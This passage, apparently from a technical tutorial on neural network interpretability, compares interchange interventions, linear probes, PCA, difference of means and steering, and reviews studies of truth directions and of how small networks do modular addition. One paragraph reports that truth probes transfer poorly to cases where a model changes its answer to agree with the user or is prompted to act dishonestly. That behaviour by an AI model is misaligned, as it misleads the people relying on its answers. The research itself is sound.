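A swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. It has three neurons with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

$$0\times h_1+2\times h_2+1\times h_3$$

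The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. The output therefore depends on the input only through the third.

The next swap is along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third. Copying the value from *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried *x*. This happens because the difference in the disconnected first neuron activates the dormant second one.

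Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops at "John gave something to", the model completes it with "Mary". They used DAS to look for directions representing which name came first. They then split each one into a part that later weights can read and a part that has no effect on them, and swapped only the readable part.

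| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the original answer | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping all the neurons had no useful effect, but swapping one direction within them cut the preference almost in half. Most of that effect disappeared when they swapped only the readable part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect and matched earlier findings about how the model does this task. They conclude that swaps in the residual stream are safer than swaps among a layer's neurons.

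Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct direction. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) In the copying network, the third neuron is clearly the correct direction, and swapping it changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), lies among the combinations of neurons that cancel out in the output. Swapping only the readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. By Makelov and colleagues' criterion, the third neuron would also count as an illusion.

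Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers means finding nothing, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right. Their own DAS studies often reach about 85%. They see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent information.

They are right that losing the effect in the readable part is not enough to reject a direction, and that the GPT-2 result was weak to begin with. But requiring high interchange accuracy would not exclude the misleading direction in the copying network, because that swap works every time, by giving the second neuron a value that no input produces. The swap shows how the network *could* respond, but not how it copies numbers in ordinary runs. A researcher who wants to explain ordinary behaviour should therefore also check that the edited activations resemble ones the network produces by itself.

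### Features that nobody has proposed

Each of these tests starts with a researcher's idea of what the network might represent. INLP and LEACE need labels, and DAS needs an algorithm with named intermediate results. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, perfect interventions on the easy feature would not have revealed the hard one. Even for a named feature, intervening along the directions of two probes with similar accuracy can have different effects.

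If swapping an entire activation vector changes the network's answer but swapping only the proposed direction does not, the network is using something else at that location. The swap does not show what that is, so the researcher has to return to the activations to form another hypothesis.

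## How PCA and probes weigh the same directions

Researchers can use either PCA or a linear probe to choose a direction to test by intervention. The two methods often give almost perpendicular directions from the same activations, because PCA ranks directions by their variance, whereas a regression probe divides by variance when computing its weights. Without a ridge penalty, a probe can therefore give most of its weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary.

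### One formula for the weights

To compare the two methods, we can describe each activation by its values along the principal components instead of its original columns. As before, $z_{ik}$ is the value of activation $i$ along component $k$, and $s_k$ is the variance along that component. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use these coordinates to find the weight $w_k$ that ridge regression gives each component. If $y_i$ is the target with its mean subtracted, the regression minimises

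$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_k w_kz_{ik}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

This formula sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so λ here corresponds to *n* times the λ in the earlier ridge regression formula.

Multiplying out the square gives some terms that involve two different components, but these add up to zero because values along different principal components are uncorrelated. The problem therefore splits into a separate one for each component, which is to minimise

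$$(ns_k+\lambda)\,w_k^2-2n\,\mathrm{cov}_k\,w_k$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_k=\frac1n\sum_i z_{ik}y_i$ is the component's covariance with the target. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$w_k=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_k}{s_k+\lambda/n}$$

With no penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. With a very strong penalty, λ/*n* is much larger than any of the variances, so every covariance is divided by almost the same number. The weight vector then shrinks towards zero, but its direction approaches that of the vector of covariances.

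For two classes of equal size, labelled 1 and −1, the covariance direction is the difference between the class averages. If these averages are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and $\bar x$ is the overall average, the vector of covariances is

$$\tfrac12(\mu_+-\bar x)-\tfrac12(\mu_--\bar x)=\tfrac12(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

Unequal class sizes change the length of this vector but not its direction.

### An example with three directions

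Suppose we have 1,000 activations, a target with a variance of 1, and three principal components, A, B and C. A is unrelated to the target, and B carries most of the information about it. C is also unrelated, but has a correlation of 0.03 with the target by chance. With $n$ activations, chance correlations are typically about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.032 here.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
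| Correlation with target | 0 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Covariance with target | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0003 |
| Probe weight, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Probe weight, λ = 100 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

PCA ranks A first because A accounts for 96% of the variance. The unpenalised probe gives A no weight and C 98% of its squared weight, so the probe's direction is about 81 degrees from B.

The probe still predicts well because activations typically differ from the mean by only 0.01 along C, which changes a prediction by about 0.03, compared with 0.9 for B. But if the network uses B, an interchange intervention along the probe's direction will barely affect the output, because it transfers only about 2% of the difference in B between two inputs. A penalty of λ = 100 adds 0.1 to each divisor. This barely changes B's weight, but it reduces C's weight a thousandfold and brings the probe's direction to within half a degree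 of B.

A penalty can be too strong. If A also had a chance correlation of 0.03 with the target, its covariance would be 0.3. Its weight would be a negligible 0.003 without a penalty, but a sixth of B's with an extremely strong one. The penalty also shrinks a real low-variance feature just as it shrinks noise. If the network did use C, and C's correlation with the target were 0.4, λ = 100 would still reduce its weight a thousandfold. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature can matter despite having low variance, though the feature's variance in their networks was not nearly this low.

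### Accurate probes with no effect on the output

Emneby and colleagues tested this account on two networks. The first was a small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained in 2024 on sequences from an artificial process called Mess3. The process moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities sum to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues had shown that linear probes could recover the triangle almost perfectly from the residual stream, but had not tested whether the network used the probes' directions.

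Emneby and colleagues ran the network on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so their data had no sampling noise. They then shifted the activations to represent a different belief state and compared the network's prediction with the correct prediction for that state, which they could calculate exactly.

The second network was the language model Llama-2-7B, which they gave 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted probes for the person's birth year to the layer-8 activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they copied the value along it from one person's activation to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the first person's.

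The table compares an unpenalised probe, the ridge probe whose λ gave the best intervention results, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches directly for a direction where swapping the values along it has the predicted effect. The losses are mean squared errors. For DAS, the probe loss comes from a regression on the values along its directions.

| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
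|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe predicted best, but intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved this loss. On Mess3, each method finds a plane because a belief state has two degrees of freedom, and the angle given is the larger of the two angles between the planes.

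Testing on new data revealed the problem in only one of the networks. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Llama probes to 80% of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. On held-out Mess3 sequences, however, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe (0.00043 against 0.0049), and still had no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain the main Mess3 result, since those probes used every sequence. Emneby and colleagues do not say where the small covariances come from. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Values along it differ by only about a billionth, so rounding errors may have contributed.

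They also tested whether the heavily weighted components affected the output in combination, by restricting DAS to the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised Llama probe. DAS found no direction that did. These components held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the test did not cover everything the probe relied on. The same test on Mess3 covered over 99.9% of the weight and also found no such direction.

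The good probe's direction differed from the direction with the most variance. In Llama, the ridge probe gave little weight to the first principal component, whose variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times that of the probe's direction. As λ grew, the Llama probe's direction turned steadily towards the DAS direction and then away again.

Emneby and colleagues chose λ using the same intervention loss by which they judged the probe, but this is unlikely to explain the ridge probe's 26-degree angle to DAS. They chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted without any intervention data, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Choosing λ this way does mean that anyone following their advice must run interventions as well as fit probes.

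The paper states several limits. Even the best directions only partly controlled the output, and Llama-2-7B was the only language model tested. The formula applies to regression on numerical targets, while most probes are logistic classifiers. The formula also explains only why an unpenalised probe can go wrong, and doesn't guarantee that a penalised one will find the direction the network uses.

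### Difference of means and related methods

The *difference of means* is a direction that takes no fitting at all, since it is just the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a probe that uses it a mass-mean probe. It is the direction that ridge regression approaches as the penalty grows. At the other extreme is *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes:

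$$w_{\text{LDA}}=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

For two classes, an unpenalised regression gives the same direction. Marks and Tegmark also proved that logistic regression finds this direction if there is unlimited data and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

In the earlier example about cats and happiness, if the two features are independent and there is little other variation, the difference of means for cats is (1, 0), the vector that the network adds. LDA gives a multiple of (1, −0.75), a probe whose output happiness doesn't affect. But adding that vector to an activation also changes the second column, which has nothing to do with cats. The difference of means is therefore a more natural choice for intervening, while LDA is better for prediction if there is enough data to estimate the covariance matrix.

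Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a classifier can give a large weight to a recording channel that carries no signal of interest, because the channel helps to cancel noise in others. Their remedy is to multiply the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the data. An unpenalised regression has weights $w=C^{-1}c$, where $c$ is the vector of covariances with the target, so

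$$Cw=CC^{-1}c=c$$

In the example with three directions, this turns the weights of 0.45 for B and 3 for C back into covariances of 1.8 and 0.0003. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies a similar correction to the directions of concepts in neural networks. It reports that classifier weights predict a concept accurately but are poor estimates of its direction.

The first component of *partial least squares* (PLS) is the direction in which the activations have the greatest covariance with the target. PCA instead finds the direction with the greatest variance, and unpenalised regression finds the one with the greatest correlation with the target. The covariance is proportional to this correlation times the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. In the example, PCA gives A and PLS gives a direction almost identical to B. PLS then finds further components in what remains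 after removing the first, so it can also reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

All these methods look for straight lines or flat planes along which the target changes. *Supervised multidimensional scaling* (SMDS), from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, lets the researcher propose another shape. For dates, the shape might be a circle. If δ is the difference between two dates as a fraction of a year, their distance on a circle of radius 1 is

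$$d=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta)\big)$$

This makes 31 December and 1 January close neighbours and puts January opposite July. SMDS then looks for a linear projection $W$ that reproduces these distances, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d_{ij}^2\right)^2$$

The researcher measures the fit on new data and compares it with the fit of other shapes, such as a line or separate clusters. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle for calendar dates, but different shapes often scored similarly, so they needed statistical tests to choose between them. In their experiments, adding noise within the subspaces identified by SMDS made the models worse at reasoning about time, while the same noise in random subspaces had little effect. But because labels guide the projection, a circle can fit well even if it accounts for little of the variance.

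### Predicting the activations from the features

The *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a set of features, the reverse of a usual probe, to show how much of the activations' variance each feature accounts for. In the example with three directions, B alone predicts 81% of the target's variance. The target also predicts 81% of the variance along B, but this is only 3% of the total variance in the activations, because most of the total lies along A.

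In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to predict the activations of speech and text models from five groups of features: acoustics, phonetics, speaker identity, syntax and word meaning. They left out one group at a time and measured how much the explained variance fell. This accounts for correlations between groups. If syntax predicted the activations only because certain words tend to have certain grammatical roles, leaving it out would make no difference, because the word-meaning features would remain.

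The two kinds of probe gave very different results for wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each property, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, though these numbers are not comparable because the tasks have different labels and difficulties. The encoding probe showed that speaker identity contributed less to the activations than either phonetics or acoustics. After Shen and colleagues trained the model further to identify speakers, this pattern reversed in the top layers. Leaving speaker identity out of the encoding probe left almost all the variance in those layers unexplained, while leaving out phonetics made hardly any difference, even though an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds with accuracy well above the baseline.

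In BERT and the speech models, syntax and word meaning each explained some variance that the other did not, and word meaning explained more. Shen and colleagues warn that a feature group's contribution depends on how many features it contains and how detailed they are. Like PCA, the method measures variance, not whether the model uses the information.

### Detection and steering compared

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many of these methods on the same tasks, using two layers from each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they had 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept. In the detection task, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

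The steering task tested each method by adding its direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated how well each response expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one very low rating pulls it down sharply.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
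|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe matched the difference of means at detection but was less than half as good at steering, where it did no better than PCA. This fits the account by Emneby and colleagues, although their formula does not cover logistic classifiers like the probe used here. ReFT-r1's success shows that one direction can be good at both tasks if the training takes both into account.

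Wu and colleagues put PCA at a disadvantage by applying it only to texts that expressed the concept, because centring the data removes what those texts have in common. But using all the texts made no significant difference, probably because other features still varied more than the concept did.

Counting words reached a detection score of 0.914, so the other detection scores are less impressive than they look. Every method that adds a direction scored low on steering, and asking the model to include the concept worked much better. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that result and reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

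### Truth directions

Researchers have tested all of these methods on the truth of sentences. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about the locations of cities (such as "The city of Paris is in France"), the relative sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. They first used interchange interventions to find where the models might store the truth of a statement. Activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, strongly affected whether the models called it true or false, so they studied those activations.

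In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a plot of the first two principal components separated true statements from false ones. PCA could do this without labels because the statements in each dataset differed little except in whether they were true. When Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the last word instead of at the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by which word came last, for example "China".

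The direction sometimes differed between datasets. In an early layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements such as "Paris is in France" separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like how closely the city and country are associated. A close association makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false.

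Marks and Tegmark then compared logistic regression with the difference of means. In the larger models, the two were about equally accurate on new datasets. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found logistic regression somewhat more accurate, though the difference of means also gave reasonable results. The two directions differed much more in how strongly they changed the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each direction to the model's representations of false statements about Spanish words and subtracting it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means that the answers did not change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

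| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
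| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means had a larger effect in every comparison on the smaller model, but not always on the larger one. Part of its advantage may come from a larger push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. The length of the push along the logistic direction is then the length of the difference of means multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so it is shorter unless the two directions coincide. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each method separately, so the size of the push is less likely to explain the gap there.

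The directions in the last two rows were trained on passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, rather than on factual statements. The resulting probes were generally poor at detecting truth, yet the difference of means still changed many of the model's answers, so a successful intervention doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so this test can't easily separate them. The negated statements provide better evidence for a truth direction because likely text tends to be false there, and probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on some of these datasets.

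In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found more limits by training probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on their negations, so it consistently rated true negations as false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes also transferred poorly to statements that required counting. For statements about how many of five cities were in a given country, a probe trained on that task reached 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities reached 0.57.

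Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the probe's direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. An ordinary cosine can overstate such a change because it counts differences along low-variance directions that hardly affect the probe's output. In the example with three directions, the unpenalised and ridge probes have a cosine of only 0.16 but make almost identical predictions.

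Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by weighting the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their outputs on the same data. For the two probes in the example, it is over 0.999. Ying and colleagues trained probes for different kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each on the others' data. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

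The probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user or when it was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Two datasets can therefore share a truth direction even if probes transfer poorly between them, because a probe trained on only one dataset may fail to find it.

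Ying and colleagues then separated directions that worked for every kind of truth from those that worked for only one, and steered Llama-3.1-8B along them as it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions made the model favour the correct answer more, while the general direction made it favour that answer less. The effects were small, averaging 0.05 and −0.07 on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can detect but the model does not use as a unit. However, the test gave the specific directions an advantage, because most came from factual statements, whereas the general direction also reflected cases in which the model was agreeing with a user.

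## The same geometry, different computations

Researchers may find a shape in a network's activations and show that the network uses it, but still not know how the network computes its answer from that shape. Small networks trained on modular addition are useful for studying this problem because the task is simple enough for researchers to work out the algorithm. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, *p* is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

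### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each number from 0 to 58 had its own embedding. In the two networks they studied most closely, PCA of the 59 embeddings showed a circle in the first two components, another in the next two and a third in the two after that. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* is at

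$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

The numbers go round the circle in order when *k* = 1, but when *k* = 17, each number is 104 degrees further round than the one before.

PCA can also produce smooth curves from random steps, but these networks rely on their circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to the first six principal components, one network kept its 100% accuracy and the other had 91.4% accuracy.

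The two networks differed in their attention layer. One had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input, so it can multiply together information from the two numbers. The other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight and can only add that information.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network runs the *clock* algorithm, which Nanda and others had described earlier. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the point at the angle of *a* + *b*:

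$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.

They concluded that the second network runs a different algorithm, the *pizza*, which begins by averaging the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

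The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of this line depends only on the sum. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name. Two problems remain. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, and the angle is only half of *w*(*a* + *b*). Absolute values solve both, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score is then approximately

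$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by a scale that depends on the difference between the two numbers. For 15 + 15 and 0 + 30, the correct answer is 30 both times, and the clock gives it a score of 1 both times. The pizza's scale is very different for the two sums at the lowest frequency:

| | 15 + 15 | 0 + 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, any frequency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
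| Pizza, frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Pizza, frequency 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Pizza, frequency 17 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Pizza, frequency 44 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

On the circle of frequency 1, 0 and 30 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. The score for 30 exceeds the score for 31 by only 0.00015 there, so a little noise could reverse their order. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the rest. Adding the scores from frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in their pizza network, puts 30 ahead of 31 by 0.94. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when it used only one of its circles.

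### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish the algorithms by the circles in the embeddings, so they looked at how the outputs depend on the inputs. One measure, *distance irrelevance*, is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs of numbers with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its spread over all pairs. In a pizza network the difference largely determines the score, so the measure should be low.

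The other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a score responds to the same small change in each of the two embeddings. If the score depends only on their average, the responses are identical. In the clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the value of the other.

| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of embeddings | circles | circles |
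| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The gradient result for the pizza network partly follows from its constant attention, which adds the two embeddings with equal weight. The distance result is more informative, and Zhong and colleagues treat distance as decisive when the measures disagree.

They also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its outputs with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%, which would seem like a good fit to someone who had tested only the clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows the same problem with artificial outputs. A set of waves suited to the clock explained 81% of the variance in pizza outputs, and a set suited to the pizza explained the same share in clock outputs.

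When Zhong and colleagues varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary, the algorithm that networks learned switched from pizza to clock, and the switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks may have used both algorithms, on different circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Many networks had no circles, and some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

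### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues checked that the pizza network's neurons turn half the angle into the full one by running every possible input, which does not explain how the neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the answer in the weights of the MLP layer, the layer of ReLU neurons that follows attention. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle, its phase $\phi$, and the phase of its output weights is twice that. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

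$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. In the network studied most closely, the sum over neurons was within 3 to 5% of the integral. An upper limit on the error, proved from the weights alone, was much looser, at 48 to 70%.

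Yip and colleagues then found something awkward for the pizza account. The network's complete outputs fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 0 + 30 at frequency 1, the first factor, including its minus sign, is 0.999, so the term raises the correct answer's score where the pizza's score is almost zero. For 15 + 15 the factor is −1, so the term reduces a score that was already high. The correction makes the scores more even and so more like a clock's. When Yip and colleagues counted only the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula fitted best again, at 0.99 against 0.85. Zhong and colleagues had kept one circle at a time, which removes the correction, so the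 two results are compatible.

On this account, two networks run the same algorithm if their weights carry out the same steps. Similar outputs are not enough, because the pizza algorithm with a correction can produce nearly the same scores as the clock algorithm.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clock and pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

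The number 59 is prime, so this exact method is not available. But a neuron of a given frequency is active only for answers that lie close together on its circle, which also narrows down the possibilities. A second frequency groups the answers differently, and a few frequencies together leave one clear winner. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses *m* random frequencies to add modulo *n*, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with a probability of at least $\rho$, when

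$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For *n* = 59, a margin of $\delta$ = 0.1 and even odds, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. The required number grows only with the logarithm of *n*, as did the number of frequencies in the trained networks.

McCracken and colleagues use "the same algorithm" to mean the same general template. Their example is breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links that is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the features in very different ways, so their claim does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who were asking about those differences.

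A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, contradicts them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (December 2025) grouped the first layer of ReLU neurons by frequency and examined their inputs. Two principal components accounted for over 99% of the variance in both the constant-attention and the ordinary-attention networks, including those that Zhong and colleagues had published. The points filled a disc, as they would if the network had added the two embeddings. A true clock would already have multiplied the embeddings by this layer, which would put the points on a circle.

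By contrast, in a third kind of network, which places the two embeddings side by side instead of combining them, four components each explained about 25% of the variance. The points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which the positions of *a* and *b* vary independently.

Both shapes follow from a simple description of the neurons. If a neuron's input is $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi)$ and the two phases are equal, we can rewrite it as

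$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

All such neurons depend on the same two numbers, the coordinates of $E_a+E_b$, so the representation is a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers and the representation is a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked the phases in 703 networks of each kind. The phases were mostly close to equal in networks with either type of attention, but not in those that place the embeddings side by side.

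They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally and that all these networks run the same algorithm. They mean that each network maps the torus of possible input pairs to the circle of possible sums, through either the torus itself or a flattened version of it. This standard is loose, since it attributes the same algorithm to a network that has already added the embeddings and one that still keeps them separate. It also relies on the shape of the activations, which is weak evidence about how later layers use them.

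Their evidence against the clock algorithm is stronger than their evidence for a single algorithm. The neurons' inputs look like a plain sum, which they should not if attention had done the multiplication. But the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured between the attention types remains in the new networks. Neither of the two measures separated the types in every case, but gradient symmetricity still differed strongly on average. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded to the combined angle of *a* + *b*, so attention does some multiplying. The two types of network probably differ in degree, rather than each running one of the two pure algorithms.

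Clock and torus networks both have high distance irrelevance, so a high value does not identify a clock either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports values from 0.976 to 0.990 for its networks. These values rule out the pizza but do not show which of the alternatives the networks use.

### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

Large language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle.

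They first used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping the starting month between two prompts changed the answer as predicted almost every time. Just after those neurons, the swap's accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the final answer began to work. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle of answer months at that token position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

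Next they moved activations between different kinds of question. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. In over 60% of such cases, the model gave either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114. It also distinguished 3 from 15. Both correspond to March, so a calculation on the circle of months would have merged them.

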